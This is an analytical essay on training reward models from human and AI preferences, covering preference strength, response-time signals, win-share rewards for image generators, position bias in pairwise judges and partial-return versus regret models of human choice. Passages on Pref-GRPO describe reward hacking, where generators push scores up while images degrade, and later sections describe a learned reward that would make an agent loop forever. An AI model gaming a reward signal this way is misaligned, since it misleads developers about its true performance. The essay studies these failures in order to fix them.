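Chatbot training usually makes high-scoring answers more likely, rather than just picking the best finished answer, and penalises the chatbot for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The size of the scores therefore matters as well as their order. Suppose a chatbot originally gives three answers equally often, their scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the penalty has a weight of 1. Training that best balances score against penalty would lead the chatbot to give them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Tripling every score would keep the order the same but change the shares to 95%, 5% and 0.2%.

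How much better one answer is than another matters even more when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a chatbot can answer medical questions cautiously, which always gives a mediocre answer, or boldly, which gives an excellent answer nine times in ten and a dangerous one the tenth time. Everyone ranks the excellent answer first, the mediocre one second and the dangerous one last. Here are two sets of scores with that order.

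| Excellent | Mediocre | Dangerous | Average of the bold style | Average of the cautious style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −20 | −0.2 | 1 |

The bold style wins with the first set and the cautious style with the second. The winner changes when the dangerous answer's score crosses −8, and a developer cannot tell from any ranking of the three answers whether that score should be above or below −8.

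A Bradley-Terry model infers the size of the gap between two answers from how often people choose each one, but it would do this poorly here. For the cautious style to win, the gap between mediocre and dangerous must be more than 9, so people would choose the dangerous answer less than once in 8,000 comparisons. Accidental clicks alone would happen more often than that. A useless answer and a lethal one both lose nearly every time, so the counts hardly distinguish them.

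The problem also arises when chance is not involved. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that comparing answers to the same request cannot always identify the better of two chatbots. For example, one chatbot may be better on drug doses and another on birthday poems. Two people might agree on which answer to each request is better but disagree about which request matters more. Their comparisons would be identical, so any method that uses only the comparisons must recommend the same chatbot to both, which will be the wrong choice for one of them.

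### Recovering strength from other signals

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) also open *ResponseRank* with a choice between a safe option and a risky one. They try to recover the strength of preferences from information that developers may already have, such as how long each judgement took. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also used response times, to look for real cycles in preferences between gambles. But raw times are misleading because some people are faster than others and long texts take longer to read.

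ResponseRank therefore compares times only within groups of similar judgements, for example those that one annotator made about texts of similar length. It works in three steps:

1. Within each group, it sorts the comparisons from fastest to slowest, on the assumption that faster choices reflect stronger preferences.
2. It adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the end of the list.
3. It trains the reward model with the Plackett-Luce rule, treating each comparison as an item whose score is the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer.

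Suppose an annotator made one choice in two seconds and another in five. If the reward model scores the answers 2 points apart in the quick choice and 1 point apart in the slow one, the rule gives the observed list a probability of 49%. If these gaps are swapped, the probability falls to 22%, and training corrects them. An ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would be the same in both cases. The imaginary comparison keeps the gaps positive, so the model still learns which answer won. When a group has only one real comparison, the method is identical to Bradley-Terry.

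The method worked well on artificial data. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated choices and response times in three ways, with annotators who worked at different speeds. They used a correlation to measure how well the learned gaps matched the true ones, where 0 means the model learned nothing about the size of the gaps and 1 means it learned their relative sizes perfectly.

| Simulated data | Correlation, Bradley-Terry | Correlation, ResponseRank | Correct choices, Bradley-Terry | Correct choices, ResponseRank |
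|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Random noise in choices and times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Psychological model of decision-making | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

Information about the strengths also helped the model predict which option would win, and ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data to match Bradley-Terry. The grouping was essential, because accuracy fell below Bradley-Terry's on all three kinds of data when the researchers pooled all the simulated annotators into one list.

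Using real response times failed when Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of chatbot answers, and tested them on RewardBench 2.

| Signal of strength | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Annotator's own statement ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2% |
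| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Response times did no better than a random order, and both did worse than ignoring strength. The researchers suspect that the recorded times were too crude, because they included the time annotators spent explaining their choices and answering other questions.

Using annotators' statements of how strong their preferences were gave a gain of 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Agreement among annotators was the only signal that clearly helped. With it, the model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match Bradley-Terry. The advantage is smaller than that figure suggests, because the Bradley-Terry model learned from one judgement per pair and the agreement signal used all four.

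This may explain why strengths helped more in NVIDIA's experiment. Each strength there was an average of three people's judgements, so one response counted as "much better" than the other only if the annotators largely agreed. Developers who collect only one label per pair can't average judgements this way.

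## Image generators rewarded for winning comparisons

Developers can also use rankings later, when they turn a judge's verdicts into rewards for the system they are training. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator by rewarding each image for the share of comparisons it won against other images made from the same prompt. Their paper includes a control that most studies of ranking lack, which separates the effect of relative rewards from the effect of using a judge that compares images.

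### Rewards relative to a group

The method builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way of training both chatbots and image generators. The generator makes several images from one prompt, and a reward model scores each of them. Each image's reward is then its distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

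Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and images with a negative advantage less likely. An image that scores 0.90 therefore becomes less likely if the others in its group scored 0.95.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between the images' scores. Suppose three images score 0.900, 0.902 and 0.904. The mean is 0.902 and the standard deviation is about 0.0016, so the advantages are about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give the same advantages. A gap of 0.002, which may be only a quirk of the reward model, therefore affects the generator's training as much as a gap of 0.4.

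Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage" and say it causes reward hacking, in which scores keep rising while the images get worse. When they trained a generator on scores from UnifiedReward, a reward model for images, its images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. With another reward model, HPSv2, the colours became garish and quality collapsed after about 160 training steps.

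### What win shares change

Pref-GRPO uses a judge that compares two images at a time. In a group of eight, an image that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a win share of 5/7, or 0.71. The win shares replace the scores in the formula above. The table shows the effect on groups of three, assuming the judge always picks the image with the higher score.

| Scores | Advantages from scores | Win shares | Advantages from win shares |
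|---|---|---|---|
| 0.900, 0.902, 0.904 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 0, 0.5, 1 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 0, 0.5, 1 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0.900, 0.901, 0.950 | −0.73, −0.69, 1.41 | 0, 0.5, 1 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

When the scores are evenly spaced, using win shares instead doesn't change the advantages, however close the scores are. In the last row, the two weaker images are almost tied, and their advantages are 0.04 apart when computed from scores but 1.22 apart when computed from win shares. Win shares therefore magnify this small gap more than scores do, which is not what the theory of illusory advantage would suggest.

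Win shares limit how much an image can gain by standing out. Without them, an image that scores far above seven equal rivals in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65. With win shares and a consistent order, the best image never gets more than 1.53. If a generator occasionally produces something the reward model badly overrates, such as a very dark picture, win shares would weaken the push to do it again. This seems a likelier explanation of the benefit than the one Wang and colleagues give, though they did not test it. They argue that win shares help because they spread the rewards over the whole range from 0 to 1, but the formula divides by that spread, so a wider one makes no difference by itself.

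### The main results and the control

Wang and colleagues trained copies of FLUX.1-dev, an openly available image generator, with different rewards on the same 5,000 prompts, making eight images per prompt. They tested the trained copies on UniGenBench, their own set of 600 prompts, for which the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image meets specific requirements. They also used GenEval, an older test of whether images contain the right objects in the right colours, numbers and positions.

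| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| UnifiedReward's scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Win shares worked out from the same scores | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win shares from a pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.5 | 70.5 |

Pref-GRPO also did best on all four measures of image quality. Its largest gains over training on scores were in drawing legible text (from 34 to 47) and in prompts that require logical reasoning (from 32 to 44).

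In the control, shown in the third row, the researchers counted each image as beating every image to which UnifiedReward gave a lower score, then trained on the resulting win shares. No judge compared the images directly, yet the drift towards dark images was much weaker than in training on the scores themselves. Both runs used scores from the same judge, so the improvement came from the relative objective. The size of the effect is unclear because the researchers give no figure for how dark the images became.

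Most of Pref-GRPO's improvement in following prompts came with the switch to a pairwise judge. Converting scores to win shares supplied only 0.7 of the 5.8 points it gained over score training on UniGenBench, and about a quarter of the gain on GenEval. The pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think, also writes out its reasoning before it decides, so the experiment can't separate the effect of comparing from the effect of reasoning.

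### The appeal to human perception

Wang and colleagues justify comparing pairs as "mirroring the way humans compare images" and write that human judgements of images are relative by nature. None of their experiments tests this. The only people who judged images for the paper were five annotators who checked Gemini's work by answering yes-or-no questions about single images, such as whether an image met one stated requirement. Their answers were absolute judgements, though much narrower than a rating of overall quality. The annotators agreed with one another 92% of the time.

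Human perception isn't needed to explain the weaker drift, because the control also drifted less, and its scores came from a machine that rated one image at a time. Christiano and colleagues' experiment with a program as the judge suggested the same.

Wang and colleagues also reversed a random 10% of the judge's verdicts, which they say is roughly how often people disagree about images. The UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. Random mistakes, unlike a consistent bias, partly cancel out over an image's seven comparisons.

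### Verdicts that depend on which image comes first

Pairwise judges often have such a bias. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, showed three general-purpose models the same pairs of images twice, swapping the order the second time. Qwen2.5-VL-72B changed its preference for 25.5% of pairs, Qwen3-VL-8B for 44.1% and Qwen3.5-9B for 54.7%, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

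Position bias can easily escape notice. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) proposes measuring it as the difference between a judge's accuracy in the original order and in the reverse order. Qwen3.5-9B would appear almost unbiased on this measure, with 51.3% accuracy in one order and 51.5% in the other. But a judge that always picks the first image is also right half the time in both orders if the better image comes first in half the pairs. Developers have to check whether individual verdicts change when the order is reversed.

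Judges trained to compare have the problem too. *AesRM* (2026) reports that UniRM, a pairwise reward model, reversed 29.9% of its preferences on one set of video pairs and 10.4% on another. For text, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order of the answers lowered the accuracy of one judge, RRM-7B, from 75.8% to 29.6% on an instruction-following test. The paper's remedy is to randomise the order during training, which turns a consistent bias into noise.

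*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect of this bias on training. Pref-GRPO's published code compares each pair once and always shows the image with the lower number first. With the same procedure and Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the first image won 62.5% of comparisons. The average reward fell from 0.625 for the first image to 0.376 for the eighth, even though an image's number within its group has nothing to do with its quality.

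They corrected for the judge's bias towards the first image by asking about each pair in both orders and adding the judge's log-odds, a measure of how strongly it favours one image. Suppose the judge leans towards image A by 0.5 and towards whichever image comes first by 1. It favours A by 1.5 when A comes first and B by 0.5 when B does. These sum to 1.0 in A's favour because the bonus for coming first cancels out. Counting one vote for each order would give a tie, which loses the preference for A.

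Chang and colleagues then trained another image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using the same judge but varying how they questioned it. The table shows how often a separate reward model, HPSv2.1, scored the trained generator's image higher than the original generator's.

| How the judge saw the eight images | Share of prompts won after 200 steps |
|---|---|
| One at a time, with a rating from 1 to 10 | 56.2% |
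| All together | 55.0% |
| In pairs, one order | 62.6% |
| In pairs, both orders, counting votes | 63.2% |
| In pairs, both orders, adding log-odds | 66.4% |

Unlike the Pref-GRPO control, this experiment varies only how the judge is questioned. The researchers turned the ratings into ranks within each group, so every row uses a relative objective. Comparing pairs was clearly better than rating for this judge, even with its bias towards the first image. Chang and colleagues attribute this to its ratings being too coarse to separate similar images. The number of judgements may also explain some of the lead, as in exam marking, because each image had one rating but appeared in 14 comparisons when the judge saw both orders.

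Five people also compared images from the trained generators. They chose images from the generator in the last row over images from the one trained with one-order pairs in 54.6% of judgements, and over images from the one trained with all eight shown together in 58.6%. They did not compare the last-row generator's images with those from the generator trained on ratings.

Showing the judge all the images together is the closest of these methods to asking for a full ranking, and it was the least stable. Shuffling the eight images changed the judge's top choice in 62.5% of groups. Adding a poor image could also change which of the good ones won. Chang and colleagues took sets of three good images and added fifty worse ones, one at a time. Across five judges, the winner varied with the added image in 34% to 46% of sets. When the fifty were nearly identical copies of a single worse image, the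 winner varied in only 9% to 18% of sets.

### Comparing cars in driving scenes

A developer can also build a judge whose verdict cannot depend on the order of the pictures. *ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that generates videos of rare driving situations, such as a car spinning on the spot. Its judge compares two pictures of a vehicle in both orders and uses half the difference between the two results, so swapping the pictures only reverses the sign.

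The researchers compared the pairwise judge with a network that scores each picture alone and learns from the same pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Both networks extracted features with the same image model, which the researchers left unchanged. The pairwise judge picked the better picture in 95% of test pairs and the single-picture scorer in 91%, so comparing pictures removed nearly half of the errors.

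The video generator normally receives a rough guide image for every frame, and vehicles look worse when it receives fewer. Zhang and colleagues made three versions of each video, with a guide image for every frame, every second frame or every fourth frame. They counted the version with more guidance as better instead of asking people to choose. They also distorted the pictures so the judge could not rely on sharpness alone. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well each network detects damage the researchers introduced.

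These pairs also suit comparison unusually well because both pictures show the same vehicle in the same frame, so its colour and angle affect both impressions alike. Under Thurstone's law, comparing should help most when impressions share influences in this way. Two chatbot answers to one question may have much less in common.

Zhang and colleagues then used each network to train the video generator on five driving situations. The vehicles in their example images look better with the pairwise judge. But the run with the pairwise judge used win shares and the other used raw scores, so the improvement could come from the judge, the objective or both. A third run, with win shares calculated from the single scores, would have separated the two effects.

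### The cost of comparing every pair

A group of G images needs G scores but G(G−1)/2 comparisons, or twice as many if the judge sees both orders.

| Images in the group | Scores | Comparisons, one order | Comparisons, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |
| 24 | 24 | 276 | 552 |

Running many comparisons at once reduces the added time. In Wang and colleagues' timing test, switching from scores to win shares raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with eight images per group, and from 5 to 22 seconds with sixteen. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a whole training step took 81.2 seconds when the judge compared pairs in both orders and 43.6 seconds when it saw all eight images together.

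Bai and colleagues train their reward model partly on about 4,000 pairwise preferences, but have it score images one at a time when it supplies rewards. They chose this compromise because comparing images takes more computation and the verdicts change. Scoring images individually let them use groups of 24 when training image generators. FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score rose from 0.66 to 0.73, close to the gain that Wang and colleagues got from win shares, though the two teams' training differed in too many ways for a fair comparison.

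For two other generators, Bai and colleagues divided by a standard deviation taken across prompts rather than within each group, which keeps tiny gaps between scores from being magnified. If the standard deviation across prompts is 0.1, scores of 0.900, 0.902 and 0.904 give advantages of −0.02, 0 and 0.02, so the generator barely changes. But single scores often tie. The reward model gave both images the same score in 12% of pairs on one benchmark and 21% on another.

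*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) made the same compromise for text. Its reward model learns from pairwise preferences and then scores each answer alone. It averaged 77.1% on two benchmarks, against 77.7% for a pairwise judge trained on the same data. Computing rewards took 210 seconds per step, compared with 560 for RM-R1, another pairwise judge. The reward model took 22 hours longer to train but saved 61 hours in training the chatbot.

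The rewards that needed less computation also worked well for training a chatbot. Its accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, higher than with RRM-32B, a pairwise judge that needed four times as many reward calculations. To beat RM-R1 as well, Song and colleagues had to combine four scores for each answer, which raised accuracy to 56.6% but removed the computational advantage.

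## Reward models fitted to how people choose

Most of the experiments on text and images asked judges to compare finished items. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors instead compared clips of a second or two from a longer task, and it is less obvious what makes one clip better. A robot struggling to its feet looks worse than one about to fall over, but it has better prospects. Researchers who fit a reward model on the wrong assumption about what people are comparing will misinterpret even perfectly consistent choices.

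Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested which quantity people compare when they choose, and whether a reward model learns more from their choices when it assumes the right one. Their study is the most direct test of the general idea that a reward model improves when it is based on a more accurate account of human judgement, but it can't show whether comparing works better than scoring because they did not collect ratings.

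### Partial return and regret

The usual assumption is that people compare partial return, which is the total reward collected during each stretch of behaviour. Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare regret, or how far each stretch falls short of the best possible behaviour:

regret = best total possible from the start − (reward so far + best total possible from the end).

Both hypotheses use the logistic function σ, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Under partial return, the chance that a person prefers A to B is σ(reward in A − reward in B). Under regret, it is σ(regret of B − regret of A).

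Suppose a van starts 5 steps from its goal and loses 1 point per step. In stretch A it takes 3 steps towards the goal and ends 2 steps away. In stretch B it also takes 3 steps but ends 6 steps away.

| | Stretch A | Stretch B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward so far | −3 | −3 |
| Best total possible from the end | −2 | −6 |
| Sum of the two | −5 | −9 |
| Regret (the best total from the start is −5) | 0 | 4 |

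Partial return predicts an even split between A and B, because both vans have lost 3 points. Regret predicts that people choose A 98% of the time, since σ(4) = 0.98.

The two hypotheses can also rank a pair of stretches in opposite orders. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the scraped car has lost points so far, so partial return favours the car that is about to crash.

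### What people compared in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people online and taught them a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10-by-10 grid. The game ended when the van reached its destination, which earned $50, or hit a sheep, which lost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, and squares could also hold a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1. Participants then compared pairs of short stretches of play, usually three moves each, and could call the two the same. The researchers dropped 58 people who did badly in a quiz about the game and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, leaving 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

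The table shows how well each hypothesis predicted these preferences. The last column converts the loss into the typical probability that the rule gave to people's answers.

| Rule | Average loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Same ingredients as regret, with fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret beat a coin toss by about 1.6 times as much as partial return did, but neither rule predicted individual answers well. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because the loss on an answer of "same" is at least 0.69 under any of these rules. Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which regret and partial return disagree, so the gap between the two rules would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

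The fitted weights suggest that people only partly judge by regret. Participants gave the van's prospects at the end of a stretch nearly as much weight as the reward so far (0.94 to 1), but its prospects at the start only about half as much (0.53). Regret subtracts the starting prospects in full, so a van gets no credit for starting close to the goal, whereas participants seem to have given it some.

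### What the reward models learned

Knox and colleagues then hid the true payoffs, learned a reward from the preferences under each hypothesis, and worked out the best behaviour under that reward. They scored this behaviour in the real game on a scale where random driving gets 0 and the best possible driving gets 1, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. With about 180 preferences or more, both hypotheses always led to near-optimal driving. With about 18 to 90, the regret hypothesis did so more often.

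The difference was much larger before the researchers added a second batch of preferences, which they collected solely to improve partial return's results. With only the first batch of 1,437 preferences, regret scored 0.999 and partial return scored −12.7, far worse than random driving. In that batch, the two vans in a pair always made the same number of moves before the game ended. Adding a fixed amount to the reward for every move would therefore not change which van had the higher partial return, so the preferences could not show whether a move costs a dollar or earns one. If the learned reward for moving is positive, the best plan is to drive around forever without delivering anything. Regret avoids this problem because the cost of a move affects which route is best. The second batch included pairs in which one van finished early.

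This failure comes from the limits of what could be learned from the data, so it would have happened even if people had judged by partial return. A simulation supports this explanation. Knox and colleagues created 100 versions of the game and, under each hypothesis, trained a reward model on the choices of a simulated judge who followed that hypothesis. The table shows the number of games in which each hypothesis led to near-optimal driving.

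| Number of preferences | Regret | Partial return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

Regret did better even though each hypothesis correctly described the judge it was tested on. A choice based on regret carries information about what can happen after the stretch ends, which partial return ignores. Regret's advantage with human preferences may therefore come partly from describing people's choices more accurately and partly from each choice carrying more information. The human data can't separate these two explanations. Christiano and colleagues' gains from comparisons are similarly ambiguous, because a better fit to the reward scale could explain them.

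Assuming the wrong quantity often does little harm. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed that when people judge by regret but the reward model assumes partial return, the model learns how far each move falls short of the best move available. In the five-step example, a step towards the goal would get 0 and a step away would get −2, so a van that always picks the highest-scoring move still takes the shortest route. Knox and colleagues offer this as a reason why the usual method works so well despite describing people's choices poorly. However, if a small error gives some loop of moves a total slightly above 0, the van can collect points by going round it forever.

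### Changing how people answer

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, approached the mismatch from the other side. They kept the delivery game and tried to make people's choices follow whichever rule the reward model assumed. They did this in three ways:

- **Showing the quantity.** The screen displayed each stretch's partial return or regret, without telling participants to use it. This needs the true payoffs, which a developer would not have.
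- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the quantities and practised choosing by it, with feedback. The researchers then asked them which path had the highest "score so far" (partial return) or the highest "biggest possible final score" (equivalent to regret here, because both vans started in the same place).
- **Rewording the question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Other groups answered which path "has better immediate outcomes" (for partial return) or "reflects better decision-making" (for regret).

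In a follow-up, participants trained on the delivery game and then judged a space game with different payoffs. The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended rule. A learned reward is "better" if it led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's did.

| Method | Intended rule | Control group | After the change | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
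| Showing the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Rewording | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Rewording | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

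In every control group, people's choices matched regret more often than partial return, which supports the earlier study's account of how people choose when nobody steers them. Because their choices already favoured regret, there was less room to push people further towards it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that tiredness explains why training on regret did not carry over to the new game. Participants in that group found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return, and rated themselves worse at working out the quantity they were trained on.

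There is much stronger evidence that these methods change people's choices than that they improve reward models. The last two columns often don't match. Training people on partial return raised the share of their choices that fit the rule by 22 percentage points, yet the learned reward got worse. Rewording the question for regret improved the learned reward without making the choices fit any better. The researchers judged the learned rewards by looking at performance curves, without a statistical test. Every experiment except the first had only nine or ten people per group.

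They attribute the one bad result to the old problem with partial return, because their data lacked some of the early-finishing pairs it needs. Adding 50 artificial preferences of this kind improved the learned rewards. So even when people follow the assumed rule closely, the reward model can fail if the pairs they judge don't include the necessary ones.

The wording of a question can also push people towards an unintended rule for choosing. In another version of the game, tunnels carried the van to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that they would consider where the van ended up. The question did not significantly shift choices towards judging by outcomes, but it did towards regret, which in this game means judging the decision regardless of luck.

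### A consistent order of the wrong quantity

A developer can therefore improve the fit between reward model and judge by changing either the model's assumption or the judge's instructions, but checking that the judge is consistent changes neither. Suppose some coins worth 1 point lie off the direct route, and three vans again start 5 steps from the goal and take three steps.

| Van | Coins | Reward so far | Steps left | Regret |
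|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| Z | 2 | −1 | 6 | 2 |

Someone who judges by partial return ranks the vans Z, Y, X, while someone who judges by regret ranks them X, Y, Z. Both rankings are transitive, and each person could give the same ranking again a week later. A reward model fitted to the first person's ranking on the assumption that it was based on regret would rate wandering off to collect coins as the best way to drive.

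Ratings would not remove the problem, because a person rating each van out of 7 must also decide whether to count its prospects. The problem can also arise with text. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may be very consistent, so repeating the questions would not reveal that they are judging different things.

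Asking people to rank outcomes can't show whether a gamble is worth taking, as with the chatbot that gives bold medical advice. Knox and colleagues point out that asking them to judge the decision instead does show this. But people can judge the decision well only if they know the odds and weigh them correctly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of judgement. Judgements of outcomes would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and judgements of decisions would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

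### Revealing preferences or altering them

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express their preferences without changing what they want. That is plausible in the delivery game, where the researchers had taught participants what each event was worth. But a person who is asked which path has the higher score so far can answer correctly by adding up points, even while thinking that the other path is better.

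People trained to follow partial return apparently often disagreed with the rule. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), they rated how often they agreed with it at 4.2 on average, against 6.3 for those trained on regret. In the new game, people followed partial return in 86% of their choices but rated their agreement with it at only 4.8. This disagreement does no harm when researchers want to recover payoffs they already know, but it makes the rule a poor guide to what people want.

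People may have no settled preference between chatbot answers before they are asked. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of research suggesting that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, especially on unfamiliar or value-laden questions. The wording of the question then helps create the preference, so whoever writes the instructions partly decides what the reward model will favour. No wording is neutral. Even "Which answer do you prefer?" leaves annotators to choose their own criteria, which may differ.

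Selecting annotators for consistency also affects the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency had been random noise spread evenly around the same opinions, removing those annotators should have moved the averages much less.

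Telling annotators which quality to judge seems reasonable, since it makes clear what their answers mean. Training them to apply a rule they reject is harder to defend as a way of learning their preferences. A developer could easily check whether annotators reject the rule by asking how often they agreed with it, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did.

### From a small grid to text

For most chatbot comparisons, it makes no difference whether people judge by partial return or regret. Both answers start from the same request, and both are complete, so no further reward can follow either one. Comparing their regret is then the same as comparing their rewards. The delivery game results therefore give developers no reason to change how they train a reward model on single, finished answers.

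The distinction matters when people judge part of a longer conversation or task. A chatbot that asks a clarifying question has not helped yet, but it may be about to give a much better answer than one that replies immediately. A coding agent that has spent an hour writing tests may have no program yet, while another has one that almost works but will be very hard to fix. Annotators who look only at the results so far would prefer the wrong one in both cases.

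But regret assumes that the judge can recognise the best course of action. Knox and colleagues accept that this is less likely where people lack expertise, and few annotators would know the best next step in a large programming project. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, assume instead that people add the reward so far to the reward they believe will follow. They show that a system can infer people's goals from such choices, whatever those beliefs are. *SP3O* (2026) falls between partial return and regret, and assumes only that the judge understands what the system's present behaviour will lead to. A judge of unfinished programming work could do that without knowing the ideal solution.

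Conditions were also more favorable than in typical annotation. Participants knew the exact payoffs, the stretches lasted only a few moves, and the researchers removed anyone who misunderstood the game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded 33 of 60 people from their rewording experiment. In their training experiment, they excluded 9 of the 19 people trained on partial return but only 1 of the 11 trained on regret, so the groups they compared may have differed in more than their training.

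Nobody can calculate the true regret of half a conversation, so a developer could not give annotators the same exact feedback when training them on text. It would be much easier to reword the question. A developer could show annotators two unfinished pieces of work, then ask some which has achieved more so far and others which they would rather take over and finish. If the answers differed, the wording would affect which quantity people judge. The developer would still have to train a reward model on each set of answers and compare the finished work to find out which wording is better.
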